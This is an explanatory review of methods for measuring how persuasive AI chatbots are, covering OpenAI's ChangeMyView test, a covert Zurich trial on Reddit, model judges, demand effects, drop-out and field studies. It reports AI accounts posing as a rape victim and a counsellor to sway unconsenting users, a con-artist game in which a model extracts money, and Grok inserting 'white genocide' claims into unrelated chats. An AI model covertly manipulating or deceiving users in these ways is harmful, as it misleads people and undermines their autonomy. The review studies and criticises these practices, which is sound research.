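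### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI built a rating test from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about four million members. A user posts an opinion with reasons, for example that guests should take off their shoes by default, and other users try to change the poster's mind. A poster who reconsiders or modifies the opinion awards the successful reply a "delta", named after the mathematical symbol for change.

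OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model o1, sets out the procedure. OpenAI collected posts from the forum along with persuasive replies that people had written, and had its models write replies of their own. Human evaluators then saw a post with a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. After 3,000 of these evaluations, OpenAI calculated a percentile:

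percentile = 100 × probability that a random AI reply gets a higher rating than a random human reply

Suppose three human replies score 2, 3 and 4, and two AI replies score 3 and 5. Of the six possible human-AI pairs, the AI reply scores higher in four, lower in one and the same in one. The AI is therefore at the 67th percentile if only wins count, or the 75th if a tie counts as half a win. Ties are common on a five-point scale, so the counting method can matter.

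GPT-4o, o1 and two related models all scored between about 80 and 90. OpenAI described only scores above 95 as "clear superhuman performance", and rated o1 a medium risk for persuasion.

The result is good evidence that evaluators preferred the models' replies to the human ones, even though OpenAI had picked persuasive human replies for the comparison. But the evaluators were bystanders judging what would persuade the poster, and Broockman and colleagues found that both professionals and the public are barely better than chance at that sort of prediction. The percentile also doesn't show how large the difference was. If every AI reply scored 4 and every human reply scored 3, the AI would be at the 100th percentile, even if the two sets of replies changed opinions equally.

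OpenAI also showed people pairs of short political messages and asked which was more persuasive. In the o1 report, a version of o1 without its final safeguards beat GPT-4o 47.1 per cent of the time. In OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from 2025, o1 beat GPT-4o 53.3 per cent of the time. The results may differ because OpenAI tested different versions, or by chance, since both are close to 50 per cent.

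In April 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic asked people how far they agreed with a claim, showed them an argument for it by a person or an AI model, and asked again. According to Shen and colleagues, the leading models of the time came close to human persuasiveness on emerging policy topics. Those models are now long out of date, but the method is still better than OpenAI's. A reader who admires an argument but still rejects its conclusion would count as unpersuaded in Anthropic's test, but might give the same argument a 5 in OpenAI's.

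### Whether OpenAI still relies on the test

OpenAI repeated the ChangeMyView test on o3-mini and got much the same result. In April 2025, it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to track capabilities that could cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the framework prioritises risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators.

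More recent reports reflect the change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports where the models stand on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) opens with the seven most important points about the model's safety, none of which is about persuading users. OpenAI may still run persuasion tests, but a high ChangeMyView score would no longer raise a model's official risk level.

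### A covert trial on the same forum

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI on real users of r/ChangeMyView by posting AI-written replies and counting how many earned a delta. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the AI was given only the post. For personalised replies, it was also given the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as estimated by another model from their Reddit history. Community-aligned replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas. For each reply, the system generated 16 drafts, a model judge chose one through a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked it before it was posted.

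None of the posters had agreed to take part or knew that an AI was writing to them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen."

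The lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first declined to block publication, but 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers later decided not to publish. A university spokesperson said the ethics committee had recommended changes to the experiment beforehand, but that its decisions were not legally binding. The forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's data and had not experimented on anyone without consent, which is an advantage of OpenAI's test.

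The withdrawn summary gives these results:

| Type of reply | Earned a delta (95% confidence interval) | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% (13–25) | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic | 17% (12–23) | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Community-aligned | 9% (5–14) | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human replies | 3% (2–3) | – | – |

The percentiles cover users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the trial. Experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

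A delta is closer to opinion change than an evaluator's rating is, because it comes from the person whose opinion may have changed. But it is still a public self-report, and it doesn't show how far the opinion moved. In one discussion that the researchers reproduce, a poster who wanted higher pay for teachers of scarce subjects gave a delta with thanks for raising factors they had "previously ignored", which could mean that the poster reversed their view or only conceded a small point.

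The gap between AI and human replies is also hard to interpret. The researchers randomised posts among the three kinds of AI reply, but human commenters chose which posts to answer. The researchers discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. Finally, posters may have changed their minds partly because the AI claimed an invented identity, such as someone who had experienced abuse, and not only because of the quality of its arguments.

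### Why the two percentiles differ

GPT-4o's percentile of 80 to 90 in OpenAI's test and the Zurich replies' 98.7 cannot be compared directly, because OpenAI compared replies with replies, while the Zurich researchers compared the AI's average success rate with the success rates of individual users. Most users hardly ever win a delta, so an AI that wins one only 17 per cent of the time outranks nearly all of them.

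Applying OpenAI's definition to the Zurich results shows how much this matters. Take one generic AI reply and one human reply at random, and count whichever earned a delta as the better one. The unrounded success rates are 16.8 and 2.7 per cent:

AI reply ahead = 0.168 × (1 − 0.027) = 0.163

human reply ahead = 0.027 × (1 − 0.168) = 0.022

The other 81 per cent of pairs are ties, nearly always because neither reply earned anything. If a tie counts as half a win, the AI is at the 57th percentile. The other method puts the same replies at the 98.7th percentile.

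The comparisons also differed in that OpenAI compared its models with persuasive human replies, while the Zurich researchers compared theirs with all direct replies to a post. The generic and personalised replies came from a combination of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, so their results are weak evidence about GPT-4o in particular. Only the community-aligned replies came from GPT-4o alone, after extra training, and they earned the fewest deltas. The trial can't confirm or refute OpenAI's figure for GPT-4o, though both results suggest that AI replies do well by the forum's standards.

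### Ratings inside a pooled estimate

Mixing ratings with opinions also causes problems when researchers combine studies. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues covers seven studies with 17,422 participants. Across its 12 estimates, the average difference between AI and human persuaders is effectively zero, at 0.02 SD (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). But that average includes the two ratings of pro-vaccination messages, which the analysis classifies as "attitude".

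If all the estimates had equal weight, the average would be:

pooled estimate = (10 × average of the other estimates + 2 × average of the ratings) ÷ 12

Two ratings out of 12 are enough to change which side appears to be ahead. If the two ratings favoured the AI by 0.30 SD, the other ten would have to average −0.04, a slight advantage for humans, to produce the pooled 0.02. If the two ratings favoured humans by the same amount, the other ten would have to average 0.08 in the AI's favour. These figures are only illustrations, because the real analysis weights studies unequally.

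Mixing types of outcome may have distorted the comparison between AI models more seriously. Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format and the subject explained the differences between studies, but they didn't test the type of outcome. When they considered all three together, the GPT-3 family came out 0.22 SD more persuasive, relative to humans, than the newer GPT-4 family, which would be strange if the result reflected actual persuasion.

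A likely explanation is that studies of the two families measured different outcomes. The families can be compared in the same format and on the same subject only for single messages about health. Both GPT-3 estimates there are ratings, while both GPT-4 estimates are attitudes or intentions. GPT-3's apparent lead could mean only that people thought well of its vaccination messages. Hölbling and colleagues also warn that their statistical model, with so many factors and so few studies, may be fitting noise.

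The overall average is also out of date, because the search for studies ended in May 2025, before the experiments in which AI changed political opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did.

### Model judges and measured belief change

Using a language model as the judge makes testing even cheaper. The Zurich researchers used one to choose among their drafts, but they posted only the winners, so there is no way to tell from their results whether the rejected drafts would have earned fewer deltas. Checking a judge requires comparing its scores with changes in people's beliefs.

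Shen and colleagues studied 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or whether schools should allow AI in the classroom. They rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful (such as serving a company's commercial interests) or beneficial. Few of the questions were political, so the results are only indirect evidence about political persuasion.

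GPT-4o then scored every transcript using instructions from four earlier systems for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores barely correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in belief change.

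Most of the nine scores were meant to detect dishonest or manipulative language, and Shen and colleagues stress that they may still do that well. The main comparison used the size of each change but not its direction, so someone who moved 10 points away from the chatbot's position counted the same as someone who moved 10 points towards it. Taking direction into account lowered the persuasiveness rating's correlation to 0.095.

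Models did better when the researchers asked them for a prediction instead of a rating. Four models received the transcript, the statement and the person's first answer, and estimated the second answer. The correlations between their predicted changes and the real ones ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, and GPT-4o did best. Details of the person's background and personality made little consistent difference.

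GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the real changes, but they were only slightly more accurate than predicting the average change for everyone. GPT-4o's typical error was 20 points. Predicting the average would give a typical error, calculated in the same way, of about 22 points, which is the standard deviation of the real changes.

Some of that small improvement may come from knowing a person's first answer rather than from reading the conversation. A person who starts at 95 can rise by only 5 points but can fall much further, and regression to the mean also makes a fall more likely. Shen and colleagues conclude that the conversation carries useful information about belief change. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the models with a formula that uses only the first answer.

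A developer comparing chatbots could tolerate large errors about individuals if they cancelled out in the average. Without personal details, the models' average errors were small, from an underestimate of 1.3 points by GPT-4o to an overestimate of 2.8 by Llama 3.1. The same error for every chatbot would not change their ranking. But Llama overestimated belief change more when the chatbot's aim was harmful, so it would exaggerate the influence of a harmful chatbot compared with a beneficial one. Even an error of 2 or 3 points could reverse the order of two political chatbots, since the gaps between them are often no larger.

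### Models that play the person being persuaded

Some tests use an AI model in place of the human audience as well as the human judge. OpenAI's reports on o1 and o3-mini both include a game called MakeMePay, in which one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. A version of o3-mini without its final safeguards obtained a payment in 79 per cent of conversations but only 9 per cent of the available money, so how persuasive it appears depends on the measure. Because the target is also a model, neither figure shows how a person would respond.

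Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, compared simulated listeners with real ones. They had GPT-5 argue with people about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid", and after each of its messages they asked people how much they agreed with the statement. About half the people hardly changed their minds. The rest tended to shift a lot early on and then move partway back, which a single question at the end would not show.

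Ordinary language models playing the listener did not behave like this. They scored 64.7 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80.0 for real people. The researchers also built a listener that tracks several related beliefs and adjusts their probabilities after each message, and it scored 81.3. Another language model, GPT-5.4, gave all these scores, so they depend on a model judge too. Changing the simulated listener also changed how the leading AI models ranked as persuaders, which is a more practical problem.

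## What can distort a persuasion experiment

Asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation gives better evidence of influence than a rating or a simulated listener, but the answers can still mislead. Participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear, leave partway through, or be bots. Some of these problems make a chatbot look more persuasive than it is, and others less. A few can also create or hide a link between ratings and opinion change.

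### Answering to please the researchers

A demand effect is a change in participants' answers that occurs because they guess what the researchers hope to find. They can easily guess this if a chatbot argues for rent control and they are then asked the same question about rent control again. Participants who want to be helpful may report more agreement than they feel, which would make the chatbot look more persuasive than it is.

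Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether people do this. In five online surveys with more than 12,000 participants, they repeated five political science experiments and told some participants the hypothesis in advance. In one experiment, people chose between news stories from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC. Some had read that the researchers expected them to prefer an outlet friendly to their own party, and others had read the opposite. If participants try to help, an experiment's effect should be larger among those who know the hypothesis:

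demand effect = effect among people told the hypothesis − effect among people not told

There was no detectable difference on average. Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment about using force against another country and by about 5 points in one about welfare. It made no detectable difference among people recruited through a survey company. Some participants can evidently produce a demand effect when offered a bonus, but there was no sign that they do so without one.

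The researchers also looked for people who had worked out the purpose of an earlier experiment on their own. In the next experiment, the effect was 6 points larger among these people than among other participants, though the difference could have been due to chance. They made up about 38 per cent of the sample, so even if the whole difference were a demand effect, it would inflate the average by 0.38 × 6 = 2.3 points. That is small compared with the 10 points by which a chatbot can move opinions on a policy, but about as large as the effects of 2 to 3 points on support for Harris or Trump.

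*Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, discusses the possibility that people don't follow the researchers' wishes because they barely read the survey. Mummolo and Peterson's data give this some support. Only a third of uninformed participants could pick the hypothesis from a list, and many of those who had read it a few minutes earlier still got it wrong. Someone who types to a chatbot for 14 minutes has probably paid more attention, and an openly persuasive chatbot makes the favoured answer plain. Mummolo and Peterson's result is therefore less reassuring for chatbot experiments than for ordinary surveys.

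Chatbot experiments with warnings also provide evidence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told some participants that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and those participants changed their opinions less. People eager to please the researchers should have changed them more. But a warning may suggest that the researchers hope to see resistance, so this evidence isn't decisive either.

Researchers can estimate how much of a result could come from demand effects, where participants give the answers they think the researchers expect. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2017) proposes deliberately pushing participants in each direction. In a chatbot experiment, some people would read that the researchers expect high agreement, and others that the researchers expect low agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the persuaded group averages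 62 after the first hint and 58 after the second, while the control group averages 51 and 49. If participants' own guesses about what the researchers expect move them no more than these hints do, the true persuasive effect lies between 58 − 51 = 7 and 62 − 49 = 13 points. A review by economists, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with demand effects and that such bounds work well when doubts remain.

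### Asking the same question twice

Asking people for their opinion before the conversation could make them feel they should stay consistent afterwards, which would hide some persuasion. It could also draw their attention to what the researchers are measuring.

In six studies, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) compared experiments that asked for people's opinions twice with experiments that asked only at the end. The effects tended to be the same, but asking twice made the estimates much more precise. Many political scientists have since cited the paper, *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, as a reason for asking twice.

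In a much larger test, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) ran six short experiments on each of three samples, with 13,163 American adults in total, and randomly assigned people to answer a question once or twice. Asking twice reduced the estimated effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons, by an average of 20 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 11.5 to 28.5). It also roughly halved the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Putting more questions between the two measurements did not prevent the estimated effect from shrinking.

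Whether that is a good bargain depends on the size of the experiment. The total error combines the 20 per cent bias with chance:

typical error when asking twice = √((0.2 × effect)² + (0.5 × standard error)²)

Suppose the true effect is 10 points, and asking twice halves the standard error but biases the estimate by a fifth of the effect, or 2 points. If asking only at the end gives a standard error of 3 points, asking twice gives a smaller typical error of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points. In a larger experiment, where asking only at the end gives a standard error of 1 point, asking twice gives a larger typical error of √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.1 points. On these assumptions, asking only at the end is more accurate when the true effect is more than about 4.3 times that design's standard error.

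The largest political experiments with chatbots are well past that point, so they may understate persuasion. If they miss a fifth of the effect, a measured effect of 10 points would mean a true effect of 12.5. But Jordan and colleagues tested brief texts and question wordings, so the loss after a real conversation could be larger or smaller. If the loss is about the same for every chatbot, it won't change which one appears more persuasive. A later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, still recommends asking twice, but in "many" applications rather than the earlier version's "most".

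The same experiments give another reason to record first answers instead of relying on memory. In three of the six, Jordan and colleagues asked people who had answered twice whether their view had changed. About 30 per cent had given a different answer the second time. Of those, 39 per cent described the change correctly, 50 per cent said they hadn't changed, and 11 per cent reported a change in the wrong direction. People who can't recall their first answer will find it hard to stay consistent with it, which may be why the loss isn't larger.

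### What the comparison group does

A persuasive effect is always relative to something. Depending on the comparison, the same conversation can look very persuasive or hardly persuasive at all.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 5,198 people on whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Some discussed the question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued in favour. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models on the same question against a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds. The *Science* study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues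 compared a conversation with GPT-4o to a 200-word message written by the same model.

| Chatbot | Comparison group | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Chen and colleagues) | Unrelated video | 0.363 on a five-point scale |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Chen and colleagues) | Teacher's persuasive video | 0.014 on a five-point scale |
| Four models (Chen, Kalla and Le) | Unrelated video | 20.3 more supporters per 100 people |
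| Four models (Chen, Kalla and Le) | Short persuasive video | 6.8 more supporters per 100 people |
| GPT-4o (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | No persuasion | About 10 pp |
| GPT-4o (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | 200-word message | 2.9 pp |

A static message or a campaign video is the right comparison for testing whether a conversation adds anything to cheaper methods, but it removes most of the influence that a user would want to know about. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still have persuaded people even though its difference from the teacher's video was 0.014.

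A control group that does nothing has the opposite weakness, because any effect of simply using a chatbot counts as persuasion. This probably overstates persuasion a little, though boredom could make people less receptive. In Chen, Kalla and Le's experiment, a technical fault showed some participants a blank page instead of a persuasive video about the minimum wage, and the researchers moved them into the control group. The comparison is still fair because random assignment had determined who saw the blank page, but the control group now mixed people who had watched something with people who had watched nothing.

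An unrelated chat is usually the best choice for studying ratings because it gives every participant a chatbot to rate. But, as in the Hong Kong experiment, it doesn't control for the effect of thinking about the issue.

### People who leave early

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they don't stay alike if different kinds of people leave. Suppose that each group has 100 members, of whom 50 rate a policy at 30 and 50 rate it at 70. The chatbot changes nobody's mind, but 20 of the opponents find it irritating and quit before the final question. The average among the 80 who remain is:

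(30 × 30 + 50 × 70) ÷ 80 = 55

Nobody leaves the control group, so its average is still 50. The chatbot appears to have a persuasive effect of 5 points when its true effect is zero.

Adjusting for starting opinions would correct this, because the people who left all started at 30. It can't correct for traits that nobody measured. Suppose instead that half of the 50 opponents would move by 10 points and the other half would not move, so the true average is 5 points. If 20 of the people who would not move quit, the average among the remaining 30 is 250 ÷ 30 = 8.3 points, even though everyone started with the same opinion.

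Drop-out also distorts the link between ratings and persuasion. People who dislike a chatbot enough to leave never rate it, so its average rating is too high. Their absence also makes it harder to tell whether a disliked chatbot can still persuade.

The risk from selective drop-out is greatest in follow-ups. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 3,412 of the 5,198 participants (66 per cent) returned after five weeks. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked everyone from their three policy experiments to answer again, and 2,782 people did. Return rates did not differ between people who had talked with an AI and those who had talked with a human. Because groups with equal return rates can still lose different kinds of people, the researchers gave more weight to returning participants who resembled the missing ones, and calculated how far selective drop-out could have changed the result. The AI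 remained more persuasive than humans in both analyses.

Asking more questions at the start may drive people away. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* points out that the expected gain in precision assumes that the sample stays the same size. People who leave before random assignment don't bias the comparison, but they do make it less precise. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it by adding participants would take four times as many. An opening question that halved the standard error would therefore still improve precision unless it drove away at least three quarters of the sample.

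### Paid participants and false ones

Most of these experiments use people who take surveys for money. In Jordan and colleagues' study, the typical participant from Prolific, a recruitment website, had completed at least 30 surveys in the previous month, compared with two for the typical member of a panel recruited by random sampling. Experienced participants could be better at guessing what researchers want, or too jaded to care. But Jordan and colleagues found that experience made little difference to the effect of asking twice.

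Repeat participants can distort a comparison when one group has more of them than another. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's 2024 test of written arguments had many more repeat participants among readers of human arguments than among readers of AI arguments. Some of the measured difference in persuasiveness could therefore have come from differences between the readers.

Paid volunteers may also differ from people who would never choose to discuss politics with a machine. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found that the AI had a statistically significant advantage over humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. Experiments also show people arguments they might never have seen otherwise, so the measured effect doesn't predict the effect of everyday use.

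A newer worry is that some participants are AI programs. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that answers surveys by itself. It faced checks that included logic puzzles, instructions to follow, and questions designed to expose machines, and it passed 99.8 per cent of the time, according to the abstract quoted in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025). Euronews' *AI poses ‘existential threat’ to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* (2025) reports Westwood's warning that people could easily program such respondents to push a survey's results in a chosen direction.

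This shows what a program can do but doesn't measure how many are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others had overstated their case and confused separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have a stake in the question. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes an analysis, also with authors from Prolific, that found little sign of chatbots so far. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher who wasn't involved, called the analysis "rigorous" but thought organised fraud by humans was the broader problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* supports this view with evidence that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English who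 filled in surveys for the money.

Respondents who click at random and language models posing as people would bias an experiment differently. Random clickers don't respond to the chatbot's arguments, so if they make up a tenth of the sample, a true effect of 10 points shrinks to about 9. A language model processes the arguments and may report whatever change of opinion seems plausible for the person it is imitating.

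A program posing as a participant would probably also rate the chatbot highly whenever it reported being persuaded. Suppose that ratings and opinion change are unrelated among real people but correlate at 0.9 among programs, which make up a tenth of the sample. If the programs' answers have the same average and spread as people's, the whole sample will show a correlation of 0.09. If the programs' ratings and opinion change are also both one standard deviation higher on average than people's, the correlation rises to about 0.17. Researchers could mistake this for a modest link between ratings and persuasion among people.

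### How long the effects last

Several experiments asked for people's opinions again weeks or months later. The figures for Chen and colleagues are on a five-point scale, where 0.363 equals about 9 points out of 100.

| Persuader | Straight after | At follow-up | Delay | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) | – | – | One month | 36–42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Chen and colleagues) | 0.363 | 0.206 | Five weeks | 57% |
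| Teacher's video (Chen and colleagues) | 0.349 | 0.196 | Five weeks | 56% |
| AI (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | Median of ten months | 14% |
| Humans (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | Median of ten months | 5% |

The moral leanings in Lyu and colleagues' first experiment lasted better, but they were measured after a much shorter delay. Roughly 60 to 75 per cent of the gap between the groups remained after two weeks.

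The effects don't seem to fade at a steady rate. After ten months, 1.9 of the 12.9 points remained, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. Almost none would have remained if the effect had fallen to 39 per cent of its size every month, as GPT-4o's did in the first month. Perhaps most of a conversation's effect wears off quickly and a small part lasts. But the experiments used different models and issues, so this is only a guess.

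Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that a lasting effect is evidence against a pure demand effect. A participant who moved the slider to please the researchers has little reason to remember ten months later which way to move it, and someone who clicked carelessly has even less. This is a good argument for the 1.9 points that remained.

The follow-up reveals little about the 11 points that disappeared. People may have been persuaded and then forgotten the arguments or heard them rebutted, or they may only have been polite in the first session. Some may also remember their last answer after a month and repeat it to be consistent. A follow-up can't rule out selective drop-out either, because it measures only the people who come back.

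The AI's long, fast messages may have overwhelmed participants, leaving them less time to think of objections. If so, its effects should have faded faster than the human persuaders', according to the dual-process models. Instead, the AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had at the follow-up. This comparison is rough because the humans' remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

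A rating given right after a conversation could predict the immediate change in opinion but not the lasting one. Agreement produced by a chatbot's warmth might fade within a week, while the effect of a useful fact might last. A test of whether ratings predict influence therefore has to specify when it measures influence.

### Opinions and actions

Even a sincere and lasting change of opinion may not change what people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that in the petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (*PNAS*, 2026), a conversation's effect on attitudes could be uncorrelated with its effect on actions.

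Opinions may still affect actions. The petition experiments compared different models and kinds of conversation, which could all have raised both support and signatures but ranked differently on each. The first experiment also had only 15 combinations, so its near-zero correlation is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.5 in either direction.

In the charity experiment, the AI did better than professional canvassers, as it had on policy opinions. It increased the share of people who donated by 6.0 percentage points more than canvassers did, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. The amounts are harder to interpret because the people who chose to donate after talking with the AI may have differed from the canvassers' donors. But the researchers had changed the instructions that worked for opinions. They had the AI focus on what individual donations achieve because the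 petition research had found that this kind of information moves people to act.

Actions are harder to fake than opinions reported on a slider, because someone who gives up part of a bonus to please a researcher loses money. But an effect on actions can still be short-lived. When the researchers offered people a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

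### A design that would test ratings directly

One experiment could test all three meanings of "ratings predict influence". It would need many chatbots, because each supplies only one data point when researchers compare average ratings with average persuasion. If the two correlate at 0.4 across chatbots, a study would need 47 of them for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the correlation. Researchers could make 48 by giving each of twelve language models a warm or a cool manner and many or few facts. It helps to use several models because instructions don't affect them all alike. Chen, Kalla and Le found that telling chatbots to rely on information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so.

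Each version would also need enough users. Suppose that opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for people's first answers. With 400 users, the chance error in a version's effect would be about 20 ÷ √400 = 1 point. If the versions' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points, an error of that size barely weakens the correlation:

observed correlation = 0.4 × √(3² ÷ (3² + 1²)) = 0.38

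With only 50 users per version, it would fall to 0.29. The full experiment would have 19,200 users, a quarter of the number in the *Science* study, plus about 2,000 people who have an unrelated chat.

| Stage | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Before | Rate several policies, including the one they will discuss |
| Warm-up | Chat briefly with their assigned version about something else, then rate how much they like it |
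| Main conversation | Discuss the policy for ten minutes, with a coin toss deciding which side the chatbot takes |
| Straight after | Answer the opinion question again and rate liking and convincingness, in random order |
| Action | Decide whether to give part of a bonus to a group on either side of the issue |
| After one month and six months | Rate the policies again in a survey that doesn't mention the chatbot |

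Because a coin toss decides the chatbot's side, researchers can calculate its persuasive effect by comparing people who heard opposite arguments:

persuasive effect = (average opinion after arguments for − average opinion after arguments against) ÷ 2

Regression to the mean affects both groups equally, so it cancels out when they are compared. A comparison with people who had an unrelated chat would show whether arguments for a policy worked better than arguments against it. A random fifth of participants could skip the first opinion question, to measure how much opinion change is hidden by asking twice. Smaller groups could read hints about the result the researchers expect, to put bounds on demand effects.

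Participants should come from a randomly sampled panel, with a few hundred more taking part in a supervised room, where a program can't answer for them. Researchers should track everyone from random assignment onward and ask those who quit for a final opinion and a rating.

To test whether ratings predict which chatbot is more persuasive, the researchers would compare every pair of versions and count how often the higher-rated one had the larger persuasive effect. They would do this separately for liking and convincingness, for opinions and donations, and for each follow-up. O'Keefe's figure for health messages, 58 per cent, would be a natural benchmark.

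Comparing the 24 warm versions with the 24 cool ones would test whether a more likeable manner causes more persuasion. With 9,600 users in each group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.8 points. The researchers would have to check that users liked the warm versions more and that the warm versions made as many factual claims as the cool ones.

With the warm-up chat, researchers could compare users of the same version. Users rate how much they like the chatbot before it argues for anything, so persuasion can't have raised that rating. The coin toss comes later, so researchers can calculate the true persuasive effect separately for people who liked the chatbot and people who didn't. Convincingness is harder to study because nobody can rate an argument before hearing it, but the random order of the final questions would help. If convincingness predicts opinion change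 much better when people state their opinion first, some of them are probably rating the chatbot as convincing because they have just noticed a change in their own answer.

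## Field evidence from everyday chatbot use

An experiment like that would still pay people to spend ten minutes discussing a policy with a chatbot. Outside a study, a chatbot's argument can affect only the people who come across it, and most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with politics.

### Receiving and accepting an argument

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A person must first receive a message and then accept it. The average effect on a population depends on both:

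average effect = share who receive the argument × average effect on those who receive it

In paid experiments, nearly all participants read what the chatbot writes, because they have agreed to. If a conversation moves opinions by 10 points but only one person in 100 has it, the population's average opinion moves by 0.1 points.

Chen and colleagues tested how hard it is to get people into such a conversation by buying advertisements on Meta's social networks that invited people to talk with a political chatbot. They spent about $200 and got 55 conversations in which the user wrote anything. They then offered $1 to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that offer, 73 (fewer than one in 100) wrote at least two messages.

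They estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost between $48 and $74, compared with $100 for campaign videos. The comparison rests on an uneven assumption. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if people saw it as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest figure for videos, but assumed that chatbots would lose none of their effect. Each showing of a video costs about 5 cents, and the effect in the survey experiment was 5 percentage points after a month:

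cost per persuaded voter, keeping 1% of the effect = $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

cost per persuaded voter, keeping 14% of the effect = $0.05 ÷ (0.05 × 0.14) = about $7

Based on the experts' median answer, videos would be far cheaper than chatbots. Videos also reach people who never chose to watch them, whereas a campaign's chatbot reaches only people who start talking to it.

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have that problem, because it could try to persuade users in the conversations they already have with the chatbot every day.

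### Eight weeks of stealth arguments

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, published in November 2026, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested how much a chatbot could change political views if it was more discreet. They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice conversations and a phone app, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled, roughly one in 1,100.

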